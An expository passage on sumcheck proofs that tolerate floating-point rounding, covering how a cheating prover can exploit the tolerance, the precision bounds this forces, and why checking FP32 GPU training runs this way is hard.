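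In ordinary sumcheck, the values of the prover's polynomial at 0 and 1 must add up exactly to the current claim. With rounding, an honest prover might claim 4 and send values that add up to 4.0001. The new verifier accepts a difference of up to δ in the first round and halves this tolerance in each later round.

The tolerance lets a dishonest prover shrink its error round by round. Suppose the first claim is off by 1 and the polynomials have degree 2. The prover sends a polynomial whose error is x². This error is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the polynomial's values at those points add up to the false claim. If the verifier draws x = 0.5, the next claim is off by only 0.25. Over 30 rounds with random points between 0 and 1, the error typically shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁶, while the tolerance shrinks by a factor of only about 10⁹.

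Bitan and colleagues limit this strategy by proving that a low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere can't be small at too many points. For v variables, degree d and N possible random points, a claim that is off by more than Δ passes with probability at most

vd/N + 2ᵛ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c),

where c is about 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex ones. The first term is the usual sumcheck bound, and the second is small only if Δ is much larger than δ. For a dot product of two vectors with about a billion entries each, a sharper calculation shows that Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ to catch a false claim at least half the time. The computation therefore needs about 111 extra bits of precision.

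This gap makes it hard to check an ordinary GPU run. For a dot product of length 16,384, v is 14, and the formula with complex numbers still requires a gap of about 63 bits. An FP32 result has only 24 significant bits, so a tolerance wide enough to allow its rounding error would also allow errors far larger than the result. The prover could recompute the product in higher precision, but the proof would then cover the more precise result, not the one the GPU used in training.

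Bitan and colleagues left proofs of layered computations for later work. Das and colleagues have since developed such a proof, including a zero-knowledge version. Their bound on the required precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, which is a problem because every training step adds layers. Their circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so functions such as ReLU would need polynomial substitutes or separate proofs. In the zero-knowledge version, communication also grows nearly in proportion to the size of the private input, which in training would include the model's weights.
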